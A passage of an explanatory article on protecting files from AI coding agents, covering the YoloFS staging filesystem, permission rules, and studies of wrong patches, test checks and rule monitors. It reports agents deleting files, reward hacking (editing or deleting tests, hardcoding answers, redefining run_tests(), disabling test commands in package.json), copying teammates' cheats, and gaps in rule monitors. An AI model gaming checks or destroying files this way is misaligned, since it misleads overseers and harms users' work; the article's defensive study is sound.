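- The *file store* is a directory of numbered files. It holds the contents of every file the agent has changed or created.
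- The *override tree* is a map from paths to contents. Each changed path leads to a numbered file in the store, to a location on the real disk, or to nothing if the agent deleted it. A path with no entry leads to the real file in the usual place.
- The *journal* is a log. YoloFS adds a record to it whenever the map changes.

The table traces a shortened version of an example from the paper. The real folder `a` contains three files, `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent overwrites `x`, deletes `y` and then renames `x` to `y`.

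| After this step | Real folder | Agent's view | Entries in the map | New journal record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Old `x`, `y`, `z` | Old `x`, `y`, `z` | None | None |
| Overwrite `x` | Old `x`, `y`, `z` | New `x`, old `y`, old `z` | `x` → staged file 1 | Stage `x` as file 1 |
| Delete `y` | Old `x`, `y`, `z` | New `x`, old `z` | `x` → staged file 1, `y` → nothing | Delete `y` |
| Rename `x` to `y` | Old `x`, `y`, `z` | `y` with the new text, old `z` | `x` → nothing, `y` → staged file 1 | Rename `x` to `y` |

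The rename only moves an entry in the map. The full example also renames the folder itself, which adds one entry pointing the new name at the real folder. The untouched file `z` then appears under the new name, and YoloFS copies nothing. YoloFS does copy a whole file when a program opens it to change part of it, so adding one line to a 5 GB log still writes 5 GB.

When the agent finishes, a separate program replays the journal and shows the user the net result: `x` is gone and `y` has new contents. The user can commit the changes, abort them or leave them staged for later. Committing replaces the real `y` with staged file 1 and deletes the real `x`. Aborting clears the map, the store and the journal, and leaves the real folder unchanged.

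YoloFS doesn't let the agent commit its own work. It detects processes running inside the staged view and refuses their requests to commit or to change the access rules. It also protects Git's history. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, whatever a git command writes goes into staging like any other change. If the agent damages the repository's history, the user can therefore discard the damage and keep the original.

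### A snapshot after every command

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. If the agent later changes a file that it staged before the marker, YoloFS creates a new numbered file and keeps the old one. The markers divide the journal by command, so YoloFS can give the agent a list of the files each command created, changed or deleted, even if the command prints nothing about them. This is useful because in most of the user reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent did not notice the harm it had done.

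To undo a command, the agent returns to an earlier marker. YoloFS replays the relevant sections of the journal, rebuilds the map as it was at that point and switches to it. YoloFS also keeps what came after the marker. If the agent goes back two commands and the second turns out to have been useful, it can return to the later state. The user can also inspect the abandoned work, which may show why the agent changed its approach.

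YoloFS uses only the current map when a program opens a file, so old snapshots don't slow down ordinary work, but they do take up space. If each of 50 commands rebuilds the same 1 GB of output, the store could grow to 50 GB before the user commits or aborts.

### Why reading needs permission first

A staged write can wait for approval because nothing outside the view depends on it yet. But YoloFS has to block unwanted reads before they happen. Once a program has read a private key, it can send the key over the network, and discarding the session's files will not make the key secret again.

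The user sets one of five rules for a path, and the rule covers everything below it unless a more specific rule applies.

| Rule | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | Yes, into staging |
| Write-ask | Yes | Ask the user |
| Read-only | Yes | No |
| Ask | Ask the user | Ask the user |
| Deny | No | No |

The user can start the agent without writing a complete list of rules. When a program tries to access a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can allow or refuse that one access, or set a rule for future ones. If the user doesn't answer within a time limit, YoloFS refuses the request. The rules can become looser or stricter while the agent works, whereas Landlock's limits can only become stricter.

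In the earlier example of a malicious dependency, YoloFS would ask the user before letting the build script read their SSH key, because by default it asks before any access to the home directory. It would stage the script's change to the shell configuration. If the user refused the read, the agent would see both the refusal and the staged change, and could go back to the previous snapshot and try another dependency.

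A prompt about the SSH key is easier to answer than one that shows only `cargo build`, because it identifies the file at risk. But in the configuration that Zhong and colleagues tested, the agent could work inside the project without asking, so protecting a password in the project's `.env` file would require a separate rule.

### Do agents notice the damage?

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the list of changes helps an agent catch its own mistakes. They wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command does hidden damage, such as a linter that deletes source files or an installer that resets the project's settings. In some projects, the agent could find the harmful step by reading one script. In others, a chain of scripts hid it, or the command was a compiled program without source code.

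They ran Claude Code, using the model Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and three other agents only without it. They did not tell the agents to look for damage.

| Agent | Undid the damage itself | Accepted the damage, which stayed staged | Asked the user | Did not run the command | Damaged the real files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
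| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

Each time, Codex's sandbox blocked the command, so Codex asked to run it outside the sandbox. The request included the command but not the hidden damage, so a user might well have agreed. The researchers counted these cases as neither successes nor failures.

In the linter task, Claude Code saw that two files had disappeared, reasoned that this was unusual for a linter, and returned to the previous snapshot. It accepted the changes in three other cases because they looked like part of the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. In another, an installer replaced the project's `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults, which the agent judged "safe and expected".

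That last case would be dangerous in a real project. The replaced `.env` file is only staged, but the agent's next command would use it, so a test run could reach the live database before the user had reviewed the change.

The result is encouraging, and the difference from plain Claude Code is too large to be chance. But 11 tasks is a small sample, and the agent corrected itself in 8 of them. If the tasks were a random selection of such accidents, the true rate of self-correction could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The experiment also tested YoloFS with only one model, which received both a list of changes and a way to undo them. An agent that received only the list might have restored some of the files by other means.

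The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them small to make the damage easier to find, which makes the other agents' failures more striking but the successes less informative about large projects. Two deleted files are obvious in a project with six, but an agent could easily miss them in a list of 4,000 files that a build has just created.

### Fewer interruptions

The second experiment used 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder, on paths inside the project, outside it or behind a symbolic link. The test program answered every permission request with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

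| Agent | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.9 | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without making it less successful. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where the average fell from 0.8 interruptions to none. Outside the project, it fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. Codex did just as well overall by letting the agent write freely in the project, but it did not stage those writes.

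The count leaves out the final review, because the agent has already finished by then. If the user reviewed the changes after each of these small tasks, YoloFS would need 1.4 actions per task, more than Claude Code alone. With one review for every ten tasks, it would need 0.5. The benefit therefore depends on letting the agent do a fair amount of work between reviews, which also gives the user more to check in each one.

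### Speed

Zhong and colleagues also measured how fast programs could read and write a staged 1 GB file in small pieces. The table compares three staging filesystems with ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem beneath them. The data being read was already in memory.

| Operation | ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in order | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Write in order | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
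| Read at random | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Write at random | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

BranchFS did much better in its developers' own tests, which used pieces 16 times as large. Wang and Zheng found that it read unmodified files at 82% of the normal speed in its fastest mode, and wrote slightly faster than the ordinary filesystem. BranchFS runs outside the core of the operating system, so each piece has to pass through another program, and larger pieces mean this happens less often. BranchFS also waits until a branch commits to force data to disk, which makes its writes look faster.

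A more realistic test followed a programmer's work on the Linux kernel, with a full build, several edits, further builds and git commits. YoloFS took as long as ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS, partly because it was not designed for snapshots and the researchers had to rebuild its stack of layers for each one. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

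Committing takes about 35 microseconds per file. Even this very large commit took much less than the 18 seconds at which writing before checking became faster in the previous section's main example. Rejected candidates add almost no time because they are never committed.

### Who reads 100,000 changes?

A staging filesystem protects the real files only if the reviewer rejects bad changes. The kernel test produced over 100,000 changed files, which would take a person about 56 hours to review at two seconds each. Most of these files were probably build output that nobody needs to read, but a list that hides the build folder also hides any damage there.

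No person reviewed the changes in the 11-task experiment. The researchers showed that a user could still reject the damage in the three tasks where the agent accepted it, but they did not show that a user would. A tired reviewer might accept the production settings for the same reason the agent did. Staging replaces many small approvals with one large one, which people can also give carelessly.

A reviewer could sensibly start with deletions and changes outside the project, since both are usually few and potentially serious. `try` can leave out chosen paths, summarise the list or apply only some of the files. Applying only some files is riskier, because the agent tested all its changes together.

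The user may also edit a file while the agent's version is staged, and committing that version could then overwrite the user's edit. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts to other tools. But the review compares the staged files with the current real ones, so the user has a chance to notice the missing edit in the list of differences.

### What the staged view does not cover

YoloFS runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and supports Linux 6.8 and 7.0. It would not have helped in the September deletion, which happened on Windows. BranchFS and `try` also need Linux.

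These systems hold back only changes to files. Emails are sent immediately, and changes to a database on another machine also take effect immediately. Wang and Zheng propose holding such actions until the commit, as Atomix and Cordon do, but BranchFS doesn't yet do this. The systems also don't cover programs that were already running outside the view. If the agent can ask a background service such as Docker to delete a file, the service may delete the real one.

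The same separation deprives the agent of some feedback. If Ana started her development server outside the view, it continues to serve the old files, so she won't see the agent's changes in her browser until she commits them or starts a second server inside the view.

Whether the filesystem can hold back every change also depends on the agent's harness. YoloFS works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI through a hook that runs each of the agent's commands in the staged view. The user can also run the whole agent inside that view. This seems safer, because built-in edit tools are part of the harness, and a harness outside the view could write directly to the real files.

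### A crash during the commit

YoloFS keeps the journal and the staged files on disk. If the machine crashes while the agent is working, YoloFS rebuilds the map from the journal when it next starts, and the real files are unaffected.

A crash during the commit, however, could leave the real files partly changed, because the commit changes them one path at a time. In the example with `x` and `y`, a power cut halfway through could leave both the new `y` and an `x` that should be gone. If the agent had swapped the names of two files, the commit would first move them to temporary names, and a crash then could leave a file under the wrong name. Zhong and colleagues describe recovery for staged changes but not for an interrupted commit, and they report no test of one.

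The other two tools have the same weakness. `try` moves files into place one by one. Wang and Zheng call BranchFS's commit atomic, but the steps they list delete files before copying in the changed ones, so a crash in between could leave a file deleted but not replaced.

The danger lasts only as long as the commit, which takes a few milliseconds for a small change and 3.5 seconds for the kernel test. Stopping a development server before the commit prevents it from loading a mixture of old and new files. To survive a crash, the commit would need a saved list of planned changes, like the one described earlier for a change to several files. Until a staging filesystem provides that, a user can back up the affected files before committing.

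## How far can the checks be trusted?

Checking a change before writing it to the target file keeps out only the changes that fail the check. One study estimated that 11% of patches that had passed their tests were wrong, and another rejected 20% of such patches using stricter tests. Some agents also pass tests by cheating, and testing the code doesn't detect a harmful command the agent ran while working. Rules about what the agent may do, and reviews by people or other models, can catch some of what tests miss, but they also miss some problems.

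### Wrong patches that pass the tests

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) re-examines patches from three agents for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports. The benchmark accepts a patch if it passes the test files that human developers changed when they fixed the same bug, and it doesn't run the project's other tests. When the researchers ran the full test suite, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. A harness can avoid this kind of error by running the full suite before it accepts a change.

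To find errors that no existing test covered, the researchers built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests that pass with either the agent's patch or the human one and fail with the other. These tests revealed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference isn't always an error, because a bug may have several good fixes. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 of them certainly wrong. From this, they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. The estimate is rough because, with a sample of 77, the true share of wrong patches among the differing ones could be anywhere from about 19% to 40%.

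One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Under a certain setting, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The human developers corrected the faulty check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was on, so SymPy accepted ordinary points but also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests didn't include any such points.

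The same shortcut in a cleanup script could destroy files. Suppose the script refuses to delete anything outside `build`, but a bug makes it also refuse to delete some files inside `build`. An agent could resolve the bug report by removing the restriction, and a test that only deletes files inside `build` would pass.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen a benchmark's tests. A language model first writes tests for code that the patch affects but the existing tests never run. The system then creates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes further tests to reject them. In one task, the web framework Django had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so, according to *SWE-ABS*, 25 wrong patches passed without making the conversion.

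*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. A new test can also reject a valid patch, so the share that were wrong may differ. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers found that some of their new tests required details of the human solution in 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests, but some tests may still have been too strict.

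A check therefore needs two error rates, one for how often it accepts wrong patches and one for how often it rejects correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for measuring both. But it labels a patch correct if the patch passes the official tests, so any mistakes in those tests carry over to the labels. If a new test rightly rejected one of the 25 Django patches, a benchmark labeled this way would count the rejection as an error.

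These rates don't transfer directly to everyday work. Human developers wrote tests for each bug in SWE-bench, but a user's request may have no test until the agent writes one. A harness can also count a missing test as a pass, as PYTHALAB-MERA does when a task has no behavioural tests.

### Agents that pass by cheating

An agent can also pass a check by defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a shop's test checks that a certain basket costs 118 euros, but the code returns 100. Instead of fixing the tax calculation, the agent could change the price in the test to 100, delete the test, or add a line that returns 118 for that one basket. It could also make the code return an object that Python treats as equal to any number. Between them, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) and *Steering RL Training* describe these kinds of cheating.

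Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

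The range of cheating rates across models is far too wide to be chance, but small differences are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a cheating rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The overall rates don't show how much of the cheating involved changing tests, but they do suggest that the same gate could be adequate for one model and nearly useless for another.

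How a harness describes its gate may also matter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

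This is another reason to keep rejected candidates out of files that other agents can read. Vaid's agents saw each other's work in a shared record, not in project files, but the effect could well be similar. Checking first helps only if the harness also keeps rejected text out of any record that other agents read.

Users rarely report test tampering. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 45 of them as test tampering and 622 as destructive actions. The tampering count is probably too low, because a weakened test is much harder to notice than a missing folder.

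### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

The usual defence is to keep the tests and the acceptance rules where the agent can't write. A harness could do this as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, save the tests, their settings and the command that runs them outside the agent's workspace.
2. When the agent finishes, copy its candidate into a clean environment and put the saved tests and settings in place of the agent's versions.
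3. Run the saved command from outside the agent's sandbox, with the candidate itself confined to a separate one, and record the result without asking the agent.

The settings need protection because they can decide which tests run. In a JavaScript project, for example, an agent could leave every test unchanged but edit `package.json` so that the test command does nothing and reports success. The harness has to run the checks itself because agents sometimes skip them. The shortcuts available to agents in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) include skipping verification and tampering with the functions that evaluate their work.

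Making test files read-only does not fully protect the checks if the candidate solution runs in the same process as the tests. In *Steering RL Training*, a function called `run_tests()` evaluated each solution. The model could replace that function by defining its own with the same name, without changing any test file. It is safer for the test program to run the candidate as a separate process, send it inputs and compare the outputs itself.

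An agent that can read the tests can write code that gives the right answers only for the inputs they use. Hidden tests make this harder, but they may not detect much that a reviewer would miss. Gabor and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge was good at detecting unambiguous cheating, and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Locking the tests also blocks legitimate changes. If Ana asks an agent to change her shop's tax rules, the tests that expect the old prices should fail. The harness could let the agent propose new tests separately and require Ana's approval before they take effect. Running both the old and the new tests would show her which expectations the agent had changed.

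### Rules on what the agent does

Tests check only the code, even when the agent can't edit them. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a store of build files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and no test of the agent's own code would have caught this.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's actions instead. A language model turned written policies into formal rules, which the researchers then corrected by hand. One rule requires the agent to read a file or list a directory before writing, and another requires it to read each file back afterwards.

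Soteria applies the rules twice. Before the agent acts, a model writes a plan, and a program called Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the rules. If the proof fails, the model can revise the plan up to eight times. While the agent works, a monitor checks each proposed tool call together with the earlier calls and blocks it if the sequence would break a rule. When the agent writes to a file, the monitor can't yet check whether the agent will read the file back, so it checks this at the end of the task, after the file has changed.

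The researchers tested Soteria on 43 tasks involving files, documents and the terminal. In one of them, Gemini 3 Flash without Soteria fetched some experiment results and wrote them to `best_experiment.csv` without checking whether that file already contained something worth keeping. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Model | Broke a rule without Soteria | Broke a rule with Soteria | Completed without Soteria | Of these, broke no rule | Completed with Soteria |
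|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 | 0 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

He et al. report that Soteria improved success for every model, but they count a task as a success only if the agent broke no rule. By that measure, Opus rose from 5 successful tasks to 8. If we count every completed task, Opus fell from 13 to 8, and the total for all four models fell from 31 to 24. With one attempt at each of 43 tasks, chance could explain much of the difference for any single model.

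The monitor blocks calls that break the same rules used to count violations, so a score of zero mainly shows that the monitor works. It doesn't show that files were safer, because nobody counted lost or damaged files. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

Some of the rules, as printed, allow unsafe actions, and one blocks safe commands. Listing any directory satisfies the rule about looking before writing, so an agent could list one folder and overwrite a file in another. Reading a file back satisfies the rule about checking after writing, even if the agent ignores what it finds. The rule against destructive commands matches text such as `rm -rf`, so it misses the equivalent `rm -r -f`. Another rule blocks terminal commands that contain both "rm" and an extension such as `.csv`, so it would block the harmless `python format.py sales.csv`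 because "format" contains "rm".

Some indirect evidence suggests that the rules help. With Soteria, Gemini made 62 writes instead of 281 while reading files about as often, and it completed one more task. Fewer writes give an agent fewer chances to overwrite something by mistake. To show that the rules protect files, an experiment would have to put valuable files where the agent could damage them and count how many were left intact.

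### What reviewers can and can't see

A reviewer usually sees a diff, a list of the lines a change adds and removes. A diff clearly shows an edited test, a removed safety check or a password pasted into the code. It doesn't show what the rest of the program will do with the change. If an agent changes `CLEANUP_DIR = "build/tmp"` to `CLEANUP_DIR = "build"`, the edit looks harmless in the diff, and the reviewer has to open another file to learn that the program empties this folder every night.

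Wang and colleagues also had this difficulty. They couldn't tell which of the two SymPy patches was right by comparing them, so they had to read the definitions of two functions elsewhere in the library. A git diff also leaves out ignored files, such as a local `.env`, and doesn't show emails, database changes or deletions outside the project. A reviewer who needs to judge the agent's actions should see the commands and their effects as well as the diff.

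In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Poor code quality was among the reasons, so the result doesn't mean that half the patches would have done harm. The agents also used models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are now well behind the best models.

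The study uses the maintainers' decisions as its standard, so it doesn't measure how often the maintainers are wrong. There seems to be no good figure for how often human reviewers approve an agent's destructive changes. A study of careful reviewers would probably understate the rate for someone approving their fortieth change of the day.

Evidence about model reviewers is mixed. Gabor and colleagues got good results, but on unambiguous cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and model judges can be unreliable. Efroni's benchmark avoids the problem by planting ways to cheat that a program can detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to review agents' reasoning and actions, and compared its verdicts with cheating that people had identified. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model may have missed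 some cases.

In one comparison in the Soteria experiment, a language model reviewed each proposed tool call against the written policy and blocked those it considered violations. The agents still broke a rule in 6 to 16 of the 43 tasks, depending on the model, compared with 19 to 25 without a reviewer. These counts give only a rough idea of how much such a reviewer can miss, because some of the failures were unavoidable. A reviewer that can only block calls can't make the agent read a file back later.

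In these tests, the reviewer was also the same model as the agent. A different model might have different weaknesses, though the experiment didn't test this. Asking the agent to judge its own work is less promising. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, when AISI asked models afterwards about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. In the YoloFS experiment, an agent with a list of its changes still accepted three destructive ones as normal.

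### Harm that passes under either order

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidates, and 50 of them (5%) would do harm if they reached the target files. If the check catches 80% of the harmful ones, it rejects 40 and accepts 10, which is 1% of all candidates. These numbers are the same whether the harness writes before or after checking. The order determines only whether the 40 harmful ones it catches reach the real files before the check rejects them.

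| Share of harmful candidates the check catches | Harmful candidates accepted, either order | Harmful candidates that reach the files, writing first | Harmful candidates that reach the files, checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 80% | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 98% | 1 | 50 | 1 |

So checking first is only as useful as the check is accurate. If the check catches nothing, the order makes no difference. Improving the check from 80% to 98% stops nine of the ten harmful candidates that passed before, which changing the order can't do. The table's figures also hold only if running a candidate during the check does no harm, which requires a sandbox.

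The risk per finished task is higher than the risk per candidate, because agents often need several attempts. If each accepted change takes two candidates on average, the 1,000 candidates produce 500 accepted changes. Ten of those, or 2%, are harmful.

A second check helps most when it catches mistakes that the first one misses. If a reviewer catches 80% of the ten harmful candidates that pass the tests, two remain. But if the reviewer reads the same diff and misses most of the faults that the tests missed, closer to eight may remain.

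The 80% catch rate also holds only for candidates like those used to measure it. A test suite may catch 80% of honest mistakes but far fewer of the changes that an agent has shaped to pass it. Developers who switch a harness to a new model should therefore measure the catch rate again, using harmful candidates and cheating attempts from that model.
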